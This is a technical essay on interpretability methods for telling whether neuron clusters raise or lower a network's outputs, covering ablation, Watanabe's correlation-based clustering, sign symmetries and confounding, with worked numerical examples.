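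Watanabe and colleagues used a sigmoid output, so their averages would not have been exactly zero, but a nonzero average can be misleading. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, and the output's net input is −2 after mean replacement. If the outgoing weight is +2, the net input before replacement was −3 or −1, and the output was 0.047 or 0.269. These outputs average 0.158, which is 0.039 above the output after replacement, 0.119. If the weight is −2, the same two net inputs occur in the opposite order, so the average difference is again +0.039. This difference comes from the curvature of the sigmoid. If the net input after replacement were +2, the difference would be −0.039 for both weights.

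Regressing the change on the activation does recover the sign. For a single unit, the slope is

slope = cov(y − z, o) / var(o),

where cov is the covariance and var the variance over the inputs. If the output is linear, the slope equals w exactly. In the sigmoid example it is +0.22 for the weight of +2 and −0.22 for the weight of −2. More generally, if the output always rises with its net input, the change has the same sign as w(o − ō) on every input, so the slope has the sign of w.

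This differs from correlating the output itself with the activation, the method Watanabe turned to later in 2018. With a linear output, the units outside the module contribute the same amount to y and z, so their contributions cancel in the difference. A regression on the change therefore can't include them in the module's effect.

The regression has to include the activations of all the units in a module. Suppose two units have weights of +1 and −3, equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Regressing the change on the first unit's activation alone gives a slope of 1 − 3 · 0.8 = −1.4, which has the wrong sign. Regressing on both activations gives the correct slopes, +1 and −3. The regression cannot determine every weight if a unit's activation never varies or is an exact linear combination of the others.

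A simpler option is to use only inputs on which the module is more active than average. For a single unit, o − ō is then positive, so the change has the sign of w. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* does this with a model that fills in Sudoku-style grids. The paper applies mean replacement to the hidden units tied to the cell that the model is about to fill, using 1,000 boards on which two cells each have only one possible digit left. The logit of the correct digit fell by 11.4, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. These units therefore strongly raise the logit for their own cell, which an average over all boards could have hidden.

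Zero replacement avoids the vanishing average. The change is Σₖ wₖoₖ, and its average is Σₖ wₖōₖ. For a single unit, this average is w · ō, which has the sign of w if the average activation ō is positive. This holds for any sigmoid unit and for any ReLU unit that is ever active. The table compares the methods for a linear output and four single units, each with two inputs.

| Unit | Weight | Activations | Mean replacement: root mean square | Mean replacement: average change | Mean replacement: slope | Zero replacement: average change |
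|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the output | +2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Lowers the output | −2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Negative activations | +2 | −0.8, −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Constant activation | +2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | undefined | +1 |

When a unit's activation is negative, replacing it with zero gives an effect whose sign is opposite to that of the unit's weight. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example of a unit that lowers the output despite a positive derivative. When the activation is constant, only zero replacement shows any effect.

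When a module has several units, the average effect of replacing their activations with zero gives the direction of their combined contribution. That direction matches the sign of every weight only if all the weights have the same sign and the average activations are positive.

### Ten groups in a robot controller

Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, used zero replacement on a network that steers a robot. The robot has to guide a metal loop along a curving wire without touching it. The network computes a forward movement, a sideways movement and a rotation from an image. For the sideways movement and the rotation, positive numbers mean left and negative numbers mean right.

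The experiment used five copies of the network, each trained from scratch. In each copy, the second-to-last layer was divided into ten groups of neighbouring units. The weights and biases of one group at a time were set to zero, and the outputs were compared with those of the intact network. Removing a group shifted the output in the same direction regardless of the image, although only a few groups had a large effect. Left and right have opposite signs, so the sign of the shift shows which way the group was pushing the robot. If removing a group moves the robot to the right, the group was pushing it to the left.

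The formula for zero replacement suggests why the direction was so consistent. ReLU activations are never negative, so a group whose outgoing weights mostly have the same sign shifts the output the same way on every image. But a group whose activations barely vary also produces a steady shift, even if its weights have mixed signs. It acts like a bias that the rest of the network offsets, and it has little to do with the shape of the wire. Mean replacement would distinguish the two cases, because it has almost no effect on a group with nearly constant activations, but Lillian and colleagues did not try it. Their result shows which way each group shifts the output compared with setting its activations to zero, but not whether the group helps the robot respond to a bend.

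They also tested whether the same kinds of groups appear every time the network learns the task. They described each group by 48 numbers, the sideways movement and the rotation after its removal on each of 24 images (eight from each of three categories). Then they normalised the data for each network and sorted all 50 groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. Six clusters gave the best silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. The score was only 0.309, so the clusters were loose.

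Every cluster contained groups from at least four of the five networks, so Lillian and colleagues concluded that training produces regions with the same functions each time. But chance alone would give a similar result. The average cluster had about eight groups, and eight groups picked at random from the 50 would come from at least four networks about 90% of the time.

The way Lillian and colleagues formed the groups is another weakness. In a fully connected layer, reordering the units together with their weights doesn't change any output, so neighbouring units need not have anything in common. They acknowledged that the division might be arbitrary, and listed the group size and the small number of images as limitations.

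A clear direction is also weak evidence that a group specialises in moving the robot left or right, since any group that moves it sideways must move it one way or the other. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) raises this problem for models that judge from audio whether a person has a cognitive impairment. If a set of neurons supports one diagnosis, setting it to zero should move predictions towards the other, but any set that moves predictions will appear to support one diagnosis. The study therefore compares each set with 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer. For the eight sets with the largest effects in one group of tests, it also uses 20 sets with similar levels of activity. The robot experiment had no such controls.

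### Clusters built from absolute values

Later work on clusters introduced better controls, but much of it discarded signs before removing any units. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, represented a network as a graph and used spectral clustering to group its units by connection strength. Spectral clustering requires non-negative connection strengths, so they used either the absolute values of the weights or the squared rank correlations between activations. They state that the analysis "does not discriminate between positive and negative associations between neurons".

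To measure a cluster's importance, they set its weights to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy. The sign of this drop shows whether the cluster helps or hurts accuracy, not which outputs it raises. One of their two summary scores loses even this sign because they replaced negative drops with zero, so a cluster whose removal improves accuracy looks the same as one whose removal has no effect on it.

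Hod and colleagues gained an automatic way to find clusters worth studying. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. In VGG-16, an image classifier, clusters found from the weights alone, without any data, were unusually important more often than chance would predict (a test statistic of 2.54, against 0.98 expected by chance). But removing a cluster usually affected the different classes more evenly than removing a random group did. This may be partly because some clusters contain both units that raise a class's score and units that lower it, whose effects would partly cancel, though they did not test this.

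Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared several definitions of similarity between units, all of which use absolute values. One of them is based on how sensitive the outputs are to each unit. For a single output y and units i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, it is

S(i, j) = | average over inputs of (∂y/∂hᵢ) · (∂y/∂hⱼ) |

If two units' derivatives are both +2 on every input, their similarity is 4. If the derivatives are +2 and −2, the result is −4, and the minus sign shows that the units push in opposite directions. Taking the absolute value turns this into 4 as well, so units with exactly opposite effects count as highly similar.

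Because the scores were non-negative, Lange and colleagues could use a standard method from network science that chooses the number of clusters automatically, and could compare eight versions of similarity on equal terms. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. The networks divided most clearly into clusters when training used dropout, which randomly switches off units. The researchers had expected the opposite and attribute the result to units becoming near-copies of each other.

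They also found that clusters of units that respond to similar inputs had little in common with clusters of units that have similar effects on the output. So if a researcher groups units into a module because they are active together, those units may well push an output in different directions. If they do, the sign of the module's effect depends on how the researcher increases its activity.

### Recovering the sign in language models

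Absolute values can also help researchers find suppressive modules. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026) searched for groups of hidden units (neurons) in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. On each of ten million prompts, they scored every neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the most likely next token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and grouped those that appeared together unusually often. A search limited to neurons that raise the predicted token's probability would have missed the ones that lower it.

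They then set each group to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p · log(p / q),

where p is a token's probability before the removal, q is its probability after, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is never negative, and it is the same for some opposite changes. If only two words were possible, D would be 0.61 nats if removing a module raised a word from 21% to 74%, and also if it lowered the word from 79% to 26%.

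The direction of the effect is visible only in the predictions themselves. After "we could conceivably give", the model assigns "fractions" a probability of 21%. When Shilov and colleagues set a group of two neurons to zero, the probability rose to 74%, so the group suppresses the word. After "an", another group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel. Without this group, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial".

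The six-neuron group also shows why it can be necessary to remove a whole group, since testing its neurons one at a time would have shown almost no effect in either direction. With most other neurons in the same layers already set to zero, removing any one of the six left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56.

Shilov and colleagues had another language model classify 5,281 groups from the predictions before and after removal. It labelled 19.5% of them as suppressing a token. The researchers warn that such labels may be inaccurate, but if they are roughly right, about one group in five makes a token less likely, and the divergence alone would not show which groups do this.

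*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs of neurons' contributions from the start. It calculates each neuron's contribution to each of the five most likely next tokens as the neuron's activation times the gradient of that token's logit. It then compares each pair of neurons in two ways, by the parts of the prompt that activate them and by their contributions to the tokens. If either similarity is negative, ADAG sets it to zero, which makes the combined similarity zero too. This largely keeps neurons with opposite effects in separate clusters. With 64 clusters, 0.0% of the pairs within clusters had contributions of opposite sign to every token, compared with 22.5% for a standard spectral clustering of the same data.

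The clusters were tested on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Setting a cluster related to Dallas and Texas to zero reduced this to 52.7%, while setting a suppressive cluster to zero increased it to 98.4%. The probability had little room to rise, so the two effects are better compared in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The change was −3.2 for the Dallas and Texas cluster and +0.8 for the suppressive cluster, about a quarter as large.

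Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes leads the same model to give harmful medical advice. Without intervention, it did so in 28% of responses. They set each cluster's activations to zero or doubled them, generated 50 responses each time, and counted the harmful ones. For about 150 variants of the prompt, they calculated the correlation between each cluster's attribution score (activation times gradient) and the rate of harmful responses.

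| Cluster | Correlation with harmful responses | Harmful, cluster set to zero | Harmful, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3, redirects to pill safety | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| C9, responds to "ridiculous" | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| C16, urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| C8, deflects to medication safety | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| C1, unsafe pill advice | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The correlation and the interventions agree for C3, which lowers the rate of harmful responses, and for C9, which raises it. For C16 and C8, the negative correlation suggests that they also lower the rate, but setting either to zero reduced the rate to 0%. C1 has no single direction in these results, because the rate rose both when it was removed and when it was doubled. The error margins are up to six percentage points, so the smaller changes could be noise, but the falls to 0% are too large for that.

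The correlations use many versions of the prompt, but the interventions use only one, which may explain part of the disagreement. Arora and colleagues also suggest that C16 supports following instructions in general. If so, C16 could be necessary for a harmful response to any one prompt, even if its attribution score is lower on the prompts that produce the most harmful responses.

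## Watanabe's correlation method for clusters of hidden units

In October 2018, five months after the paper on matrix factorization, Watanabe proposed a method that shows whether the activity of each cluster of hidden units goes with higher or lower values of an input or output. Earlier work did not show this, and it required researchers to choose the number of clusters without knowing which number suited the network. The new method builds a tree that contains a clustering for every possible number of clusters. It describes units by correlations instead of the root mean square change that Watanabe and colleagues had used. These correlations have signs, but they do not establish the sign of a causal effect, because the method no longer intervenes on the network.

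### A list of correlations for every unit

The method needs a trained network and a set of inputs. Write Xᵢ for the value of input dimension i (one pixel, for example), oₖ for the activation of hidden unit k, and yⱼ for the network's output j. Definition 1 in the paper is the correlation between an input dimension and a unit, and Definition 2 is the correlation between a unit and an output:

v_in(i, k) = r(Xᵢ, oₖ)

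v_out(k, j) = r(oₖ, yⱼ)

Here r is the same correlation formula as before, calculated over the set of inputs. Definition 3 joins all these correlations into one list, the unit's feature vector:

vₖ = (v_in(1, k), v_in(2, k), …, v_out(k, 1), v_out(k, 2), …)

If the network classifies 14 × 14 pixel images as one of ten digits, vₖ has 196 entries for the pixels and 10 for the digits. Every entry lies between −1 and 1, whatever the scale of the inputs. The factorization method needed an extra step to put its input and output effects on the same scale.

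A correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If a unit is active when an input is very low or very high, but not in between, its correlation with that input can be zero.

### Why opposite vectors count as the same role

Watanabe treats two units as having the same role if their feature vectors are equal or if one vector is the negative of the other, even though units in the second case appear to do opposite things. For example, one unit might be most active when there is ink at a certain pixel and the output for "6" is high, while the other is least active at exactly those times.

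The justification lies in the sigmoid function, which Watanabe's networks used:

σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z)

Multiplying by an outgoing weight w and rearranging gives

w · σ(z) = w + (−w) · σ(−z).

The right-hand side describes an inverted unit, like the rewritten sigmoid unit in the discussion of weight signs. Its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights have the opposite signs, and the bias of each later unit absorbs the constant w. The network computes the same function, but the inverted unit's activation is 1 − oₖ, which falls whenever oₖ rises, so all its correlations change sign and vₖ becomes −vₖ.

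One can invert each unit independently, so a network with 100 hidden units has 2¹⁰⁰ versions that give the same outputs on every input but differ in the signs of their feature vectors.

Mathematicians have mostly studied this freedom in tanh units, where no later bias needs adjusting. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) credits the tanh version to a 1993 paper by Chen and colleagues. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives a one-line proof for every activation function that changes sign when its input does.

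The sigmoid does not have that property, but it has an affine symmetry, a broader property defined by Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*. An activation function has an affine symmetry if several copies of it, each with its own scale and shift, add up to a constant. For tanh the constant is 0, and for the sigmoid it is 1, since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1.

Vlačić and Bölcskei also proved that, for tanh, such symmetries generate every network that computes a given function. The result extends to the sigmoid, which is a stretched and shifted tanh: σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2). If a sigmoid network has no redundant units, its function and the data therefore determine each unit's feature vector except for its sign.

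So the sign of a single entry in vₖ depends on which of several equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach, but whether two entries share a sign depends only on the function the network computes. For example, a unit that correlates positively with both ink at a pixel and the output "6" is equivalent to one that correlates negatively with both. Likewise, if a unit's correlations with the outputs "6" and "7" have opposite signs, they still do after inversion.

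The pairing can mislead about how a pixel relates to an output. If a pixel and the output for "6" each have a correlation of 0.6 with a unit, their correlation with each other can be as low as −0.28. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of their correlations with the unit add up to more than 1.

Inversion also affects removal experiments that replace a unit's activation with zero. In the earlier example, inverting a sigmoid unit changed its contribution from +1.6 to −0.4, so the sign found this way can depend on which version training produced. Replacing the activation with its mean gives the same effect for both versions. If that unit's mean activation is 0.5, its effect is 2 · (0.8 − 0.5) = +0.6 before inversion and −2 · (0.2 − 0.5) = +0.6 afterwards.

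### Aligning the signs

Before clustering, Watanabe reverses some of the vectors so that units with the same role point the same way. Algorithm 1 in the paper picks a hidden unit k at random and adds up the cosine similarities between its vector and all the others:

Sₖ = Σ (vₖ · vₗ) / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₗ‖), summed over all units l other than k

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. If Sₖ is negative, the algorithm replaces vₖ with −vₖ. Then it picks another unit at random and repeats the check. Watanabe used 5,000 such steps for each network.

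A reversal changes the sign of every similarity involving unit k, so the total over all pairs rises by 2|Sₖ|. The total never falls, and Watanabe's plots show it rising during the procedure. The following example has three units and, for brevity, three entries in each vector.

| Unit | Pixel | "6" | "7" | Sₖ at the start | Vector after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.01 | (0.6, 0.5, −0.4) |
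| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | +0.03 | (0.5, 0.6, −0.5) |
| C | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −1.93 | (0.7, 0.4, −0.6) |

Only C is reversed, whichever unit the algorithm picks first, and the total similarity rises from −0.95 to 2.91.

Reversing all three aligned vectors would leave the total at 2.91, because the cosine similarity of −u and −v is the same as that of u and v. The score therefore can't be used to choose between "positive for '6', negative for '7'" and its opposite. The result depends on the signs most units had before alignment, which are arbitrary in a sigmoid network.

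The procedure also doesn't always find the best alignment, because it reverses one vector at a time. Suppose six units form two groups of three, with identical vectors within each group and a cosine similarity of −0.6 between the groups. Each unit then has Sₖ = 2 − 3 · 0.6 = +0.2, so the algorithm never reverses anything and the total similarity stays at 0.6. Reversing one whole group would raise it to 11.4. Further steps or a different random order would not help. The two groups would then go into the clustering as near-opposites, even though their roles are fairly similar.

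The vectors are also dominated by inputs. In the digit network, 95% of the entries in each vector concern pixels. Two units could have identical pixel correlations, each of size 0.2, and opposite correlations with the ten digits, each of size 0.4. Their cosine similarity would be (7.84 − 1.60) / (7.84 + 1.60) = 0.66, so the method would count them as similar despite their opposite signs for every digit. Weighting the input and output parts of the vector equally would be a simple remedy.

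### Ward's method and the role of a cluster

Once the signs are aligned, Watanabe groups the vectors with Ward's method, a standard clustering procedure from 1963. It starts with every unit in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges two clusters until only one is left. The aim at each merge is to keep the clusters tight. Tightness is measured by the error sum of squares, which is the total squared distance from each vector to the average vector of its cluster, called the centroid:

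ESS = Σ ‖vₖ − c(k)‖²

where c(k) is the centroid of the cluster that contains unit k. If two clusters have n₁ and n₂ members and centroids c₁ and c₂, merging them raises the ESS by

ΔESS = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · ‖c₁ − c₂‖².

Each step merges the pair that gives the smallest increase. In the example, A and B merge first because merging them gives an increase of 0.015, less than either of the other pairs. Adding C gives a further increase of 0.045. Without the alignment, adding C would have given an increase of 2.38, about fifty times as much.

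The merges form a tree. Cutting it near the top gives a few large clusters, and cutting it lower down gives many small ones, each inside one of the large ones. The tree covers all the hidden layers, so a cluster can include units from different layers.

Watanabe reports that the trees were lower, meaning that merges increased the ESS less, when the vectors were aligned. This confirms that the algorithm worked as intended, but it is weak evidence that the alignment reveals anything about the network. If all the vectors had the same length, a higher total similarity would necessarily mean a lower ESS for the whole set.

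The centroid then describes the cluster's role. For A, B and C it is (0.6, 0.5, −0.5), so the cluster is positive for the pixel and "6" and negative for "7". But in the network itself, C is less active when the output for "6" is high, so the centroid does not accurately describe every member.

This matters when someone uses the cluster. Suppose A, B and C feed the output for "6" with weights of +1, +1 and −2.5. Increasing all three activations by the same small amount ε changes that output's net input by −0.5ε. Following the alignment, which means increasing A and B by ε and decreasing C by ε, changes it by +4.5ε. The record of which vectors were reversed is therefore part of the result, because it specifies which activations to increase and which to decrease to get "more of this cluster".

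A centroid can also hide disagreement that alignment did not remove. Suppose a cluster of 10 units has an average correlation of +0.3 with some output, and a cluster of 20 units has an average of −0.2. If they merge, the new centroid has a value of −0.03 for that output. A reader looking at that level of the tree would conclude that the units are almost unrelated to the output.

### ReLU units cannot be inverted in this way

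For a ReLU unit, the corresponding identity is

ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z).

In the sigmoid version, the remainder is a constant, which a bias can absorb. Here it is z, which changes with the input, so adjusting a bias is not enough. Vlačić and Bölcskei mention symmetries with this kind of remainder but exclude them from their theory.

One can always rescale a ReLU unit by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that sigmoid and tanh units do not allow this. Rescaling does not change correlations, so the unit keeps its feature vector, including the sign.

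Some ReLU networks do have further symmetries. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), every architecture has networks whose only symmetries are reordering and rescaling, but other networks have more. For example, the remainders of two units can cancel:

ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1) = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 2

Both sides are equal for every x, but the units on the right decrease as x increases, while those on the left increase. The new activations are not mirror images of the old ones, so the correlations change in size as well as sign.

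Treating v and −v as the same role is therefore harder to defend for ReLU units. For example, the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes y = x. If x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the first unit has a correlation of 0.89 with both x and y, and the second has a correlation of −0.89 with both. Their vectors are exact opposites, so alignment would make them identical and Ward's method would merge them without increasing the within-cluster sum of squares. The merged cluster fairly describes their combined effect, but it hides the fact that only the first unit is active when x is positive and only the second when x is negative.

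The sign of a hidden unit's activation is again arbitrary in many current language models, including the Llama models, but for a different reason. Each hidden unit in these models multiplies two numbers, one of which is a plain weighted sum of the inputs. Reversing the signs of the weights in that sum and of the unit's outgoing weights reverses the sign of the activation but leaves the model's outputs the same. The product of activation and gradient keeps its sign because both factors change sign.

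### Digits and food prices

Watanabe tried the method on two networks. The first learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, using 500 training images per digit, each 14 × 14 pixels. Watanabe showed the tree at 4, 8 and 16 clusters.

One cluster correlates positively with the output for "6" and negatively with the output for "7". Because the network uses sigmoid units, the cluster is best read as distinguishing "6" from "7". Its correlations with the pixels show which areas of ink go with which digit.

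A negative sign is more informative when the correlation is strong, because a high value on one output of a digit classifier usually comes with low values on the others. Suppose a unit responds only to "6" and the network is always right. With ten equally common digits, the unit would have a correlation of 1 with the output for "6" and about −0.11 with every other output. A correlation of −0.1 with "7" would therefore be no evidence that the unit has anything to do with sevens in particular, but a correlation of −0.5 would be.

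The other network was trained on 270 examples to predict the price indices of taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months. One of its clusters correlates positively with the forecasts for taro and carrot and negatively with the forecast for radish. Opposite signs are more surprising here than for digits, because these outputs don't compete with each other and, if anything, one would expect food prices to rise and fall together.

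The price result has a weaker statistical basis, though. The series, which Watanabe and colleagues had already used in May, covers the 577 months from January 1970 to January 2018. Only 16 non-overlapping windows of 36 months fit into that period, so the 270 examples must overlap a great deal and contain much less information than 270 independent examples would.

### The comparison with matrix factorization

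Watanabe also applied the earlier factorization method to the same two trained networks. It divided the digit network into 16 clusters and the price network into 12. The result of factorization depends on its random starting point, so Watanabe ran it 10,000 times, with 1,000 iterations each, and kept the run with the smallest approximation error.

Watanabe concluded that factorization captured the structure of the inputs and outputs in less detail because it ignores signs. This conclusion came from comparing pictures of the clusters by eye, without scoring either method. A signed description clearly contains information that an unsigned one lacks, but it is less certain that the sign accounts for the difference in detail, because the methods also differ in two other ways. The correlation method measures a unit's role by correlation and merges whole units into groups, while factorization measures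 it by mean replacement and splits each unit's role into parts. Running Ward's method on the absolute values of the same correlations would have isolated the contribution of the sign.

Watanabe acknowledged that the trees are harder to display for deeper and larger networks, partly because one cluster may contain units from distant layers. The method doesn't require the number of clusters to be fixed in advance, but someone still has to choose which levels of the tree to show. The number of possible clusterings grows with the number of units, so larger networks would need an automatic way to make that choice.

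### Little follow-up

The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2019, but nobody seems to have tested since then whether its signs predict what happens when someone changes a cluster's activity. The closest later study is by Lange and colleagues, who call Watanabe's series of papers perhaps the most closely related to their own. They describe the series as comparing units by their incoming and outgoing weights, but that description does not fit the correlation method. Their own measures discard signs.

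Lange and colleagues found a mismatch between clusters based on what drives a unit and clusters based on what it affects, which raises a doubt about putting input and output correlations into one vector. They had not expected the mismatch, and it was only slightly smaller than in 500 untrained networks. If sigmoid networks have the same mismatch, a single tree has to compromise between the two groupings, and the compromise will favour the inputs because there are 196 pixels and only 10 digits. But Lange and colleagues used ReLU networks and measured effects on the output with derivatives, so their study is not a direct test of Watanabe's method.

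Watanabe's later overview in Japanese, 渡邊 (2024), *深層学習モデルを説明するための技術開発* ("Developing techniques for explaining deep learning models"), describes grouping units by their connections and then measuring how strongly each module depends on the inputs and affects the outputs. For the measurement, it cites the unsigned measure and leaves out the correlation method.

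## A two-unit network in which correlation gives the wrong sign

Watanabe called the correlation between a hidden unit and an output the unit's "effect" on that output. A network with two hidden units is enough to show that this correlation can have the wrong sign. Call the activations h₁ and h₂, and let the output be

y = 2h₁ − h₂

Over the inputs, both activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.8. A correlation like this arises when two units respond to the same feature of the input.

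Raising h₂ by 1 while h₁ stays the same lowers y by 1, so the interventional sign of h₂ is negative. But its covariance with the output is positive:

cov(h₂, y) = 2 · cov(h₂, h₁) − var(h₂) = 2 · 0.8 − 1 = +0.6

The variance of y is 4 + 1 − 4 · 0.8 = 1.8, so the correlation between h₂ and y is 0.6 / √1.8 = +0.45.

The positive sign comes from h₁. When h₂ is 1 above its average, h₁ is about 0.8 above its own, so h₁ adds about 1.6 to the output while h₂ subtracts 1, and the output ends up about 0.6 higher.

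### When the sign flips

If the outgoing weights are w₁ and w₂ and both variances are 1, the covariance of h₂ with the output is w₂ + ρw₁. In this network, it equals 2ρ − 1, which is positive when ρ exceeds 0.5.

| Correlation between the units (ρ) | Correlation of h₁ with y | Correlation of h₂ with y | Change in y when h₂ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.89 | −0.45 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +0.87 | 0 | −1 |
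| 0.8 | +0.89 | +0.45 | −1 |
| 0.95 | +0.96 | +0.82 | −1 |

If the standard deviations differ, whether a unit gets the wrong sign depends on each weight multiplied by its unit's standard deviation. Since ρ can't exceed 1, only the unit with the smaller product can get the wrong sign, so h₁ can't get the wrong sign in this network.

Wider networks offer less protection, because every other unit adds a term to the covariance:

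cov(hₖ, y) = wₖ · var(hₖ) + Σⱼ wⱼ · cov(hₖ, hⱼ), summed over all units j other than k

Many weak correlations can reverse the sign of a covariance, just as one strong correlation can. Suppose a unit with weight −1 shares a layer with 50 units of weight +1. If every unit has variance 1 and every pair has correlation 0.05, the first unit's covariance with the output is −1 + 50 · 0.05 = +1.5.

### What happens to the cluster

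If Watanabe's method puts h₁ and h₂ in the same cluster, the centroid's entry for this output is the average of 0.89 and 0.45, which is +0.67. This average doesn't show that one of the units lowers the output. Its sign is right for the pair as a whole, since raising both activations by 1 raises y by 1. The sign is always right for two units of equal variance if no other unit affects the output, because their covariances with y add up to (1 + ρ)(w₁ + w₂).

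If we add a third unit, h₃, with variance 1, a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others, and an outgoing weight of zero, its covariance with the output is 2 · 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8, so its correlation with the output is +0.60. This is higher than the correlation of h₂, although h₃ has no effect on the output. If h₂ and h₃ were clustered into a module, its centroid would be +0.52, which has the wrong sign because raising both units by 1 lowers the output by 1.

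Regressing the output on all the units together recovers the weights. With h₁ and h₂ alone, the coefficients b₁ and b₂ must reproduce the two covariances:

b₁ + 0.8b₂ = 1.2

0.8b₁ + b₂ = 0.6

Subtracting 0.8 times the first equation from the second gives 0.36b₂ = −0.36, so b₂ = −1 and b₁ = 2. Including h₃ gives it a coefficient of zero.

| Unit | Outgoing weight | Correlation with y | Coefficient in the joint regression |
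|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | +2 | +0.89 | +2 |
| h₂ | −1 | +0.45 | −1 |
| h₃ | 0 | +0.60 | 0 |

### Confounding and suppression

Statisticians call this problem confounding. Whatever drives h₂ also drives the output by another route, through h₁. In regression, the reversal is called suppression, a term unrelated to whether a module is suppressive. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) describes suppression as an association that reverses, shrinks or grows when the analysis controls for another variable. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) disagrees about Lord's paradox but accepts that Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each subgroup reverses in the combined data, is a form of suppression.

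Arah (2008) argues in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox* that statistical criteria alone can't tell us whether to believe the association before or after controlling for the other variable, because the answer depends on what causes what. This is a serious difficulty for epidemiologists, who often can't run the experiment, but someone studying a neural network can change h₂ and see what happens to y.

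Some researchers use "suppressor" more narrowly, for a variable that improves a prediction without being associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and age then affects the prediction. In the two-unit network, h₂ is a suppressor in this narrower sense when ρ is exactly 0.5.

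*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) illustrates the idea with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. The paper argues against reading the model's weights, +1 and −1, as importance, because x₂ contains no signal. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that a classifier using only x₂ could do no better than chance.

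This objection applies to a different question. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on a model's decision from its statistical relation to the target. The weight of −1 correctly describes the influence, since raising x₂ alone lowers the output. It would be wrong to conclude from the weight that a high x₂ is evidence of a weak signal.

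### When correlation is safe, and when regression fails too

The correlation has the same sign as the weight if the unit is uncorrelated with every other unit that affects the output. The signs also match if the other units' terms in the covariance all have the same sign as the unit's own term, or if their sum is too small to outweigh it. Checking either of the last two conditions requires knowing the other units' effects, and anyone who knows those can usually find this unit's effect in the same way.

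Regression can also give the wrong sign. Leaving out a correlated unit can reverse a coefficient's sign, as in the regressions on removal effects. Without h₁, the coefficient of h₂ is +0.6. Near-duplicate units also make the estimates unreliable. Suppose ρ is 0.9999, there are 500 inputs, and the output also varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of b₂ is then about 1.6, so the estimate would have the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. With ρ at 0.8, the standard error would be only 0.04.

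When later layers are nonlinear, the effect of h₂ may differ from input to input, but regression fits one coefficient to all the inputs. Adding the later units to the regression does not help, because it holds constant the units through which h₂ may act, including any that cancel its effect.

### Gradients as an alternative

The derivative of the output with respect to a unit avoids confounding because the other units in the layer stay fixed. In the two-unit network, ∂y/∂h₂ is −1 on every input, whatever the correlation between the units. In a deeper network the derivative depends on the input, so write it as g(x). For a module, g(x) is the derivative along a chosen direction. There are two common ways to summarise it over many inputs:

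average derivative = E[g(x)]

share of inputs with a positive derivative = P(g(x) > 0)

A small increase can raise the output on most inputs but lower it on average, so the share of inputs with a positive derivative and the average derivative can give opposite signs. For example, if the derivative is +0.1 on 90% of inputs and −2 on the other 10%, the average is −0.11.

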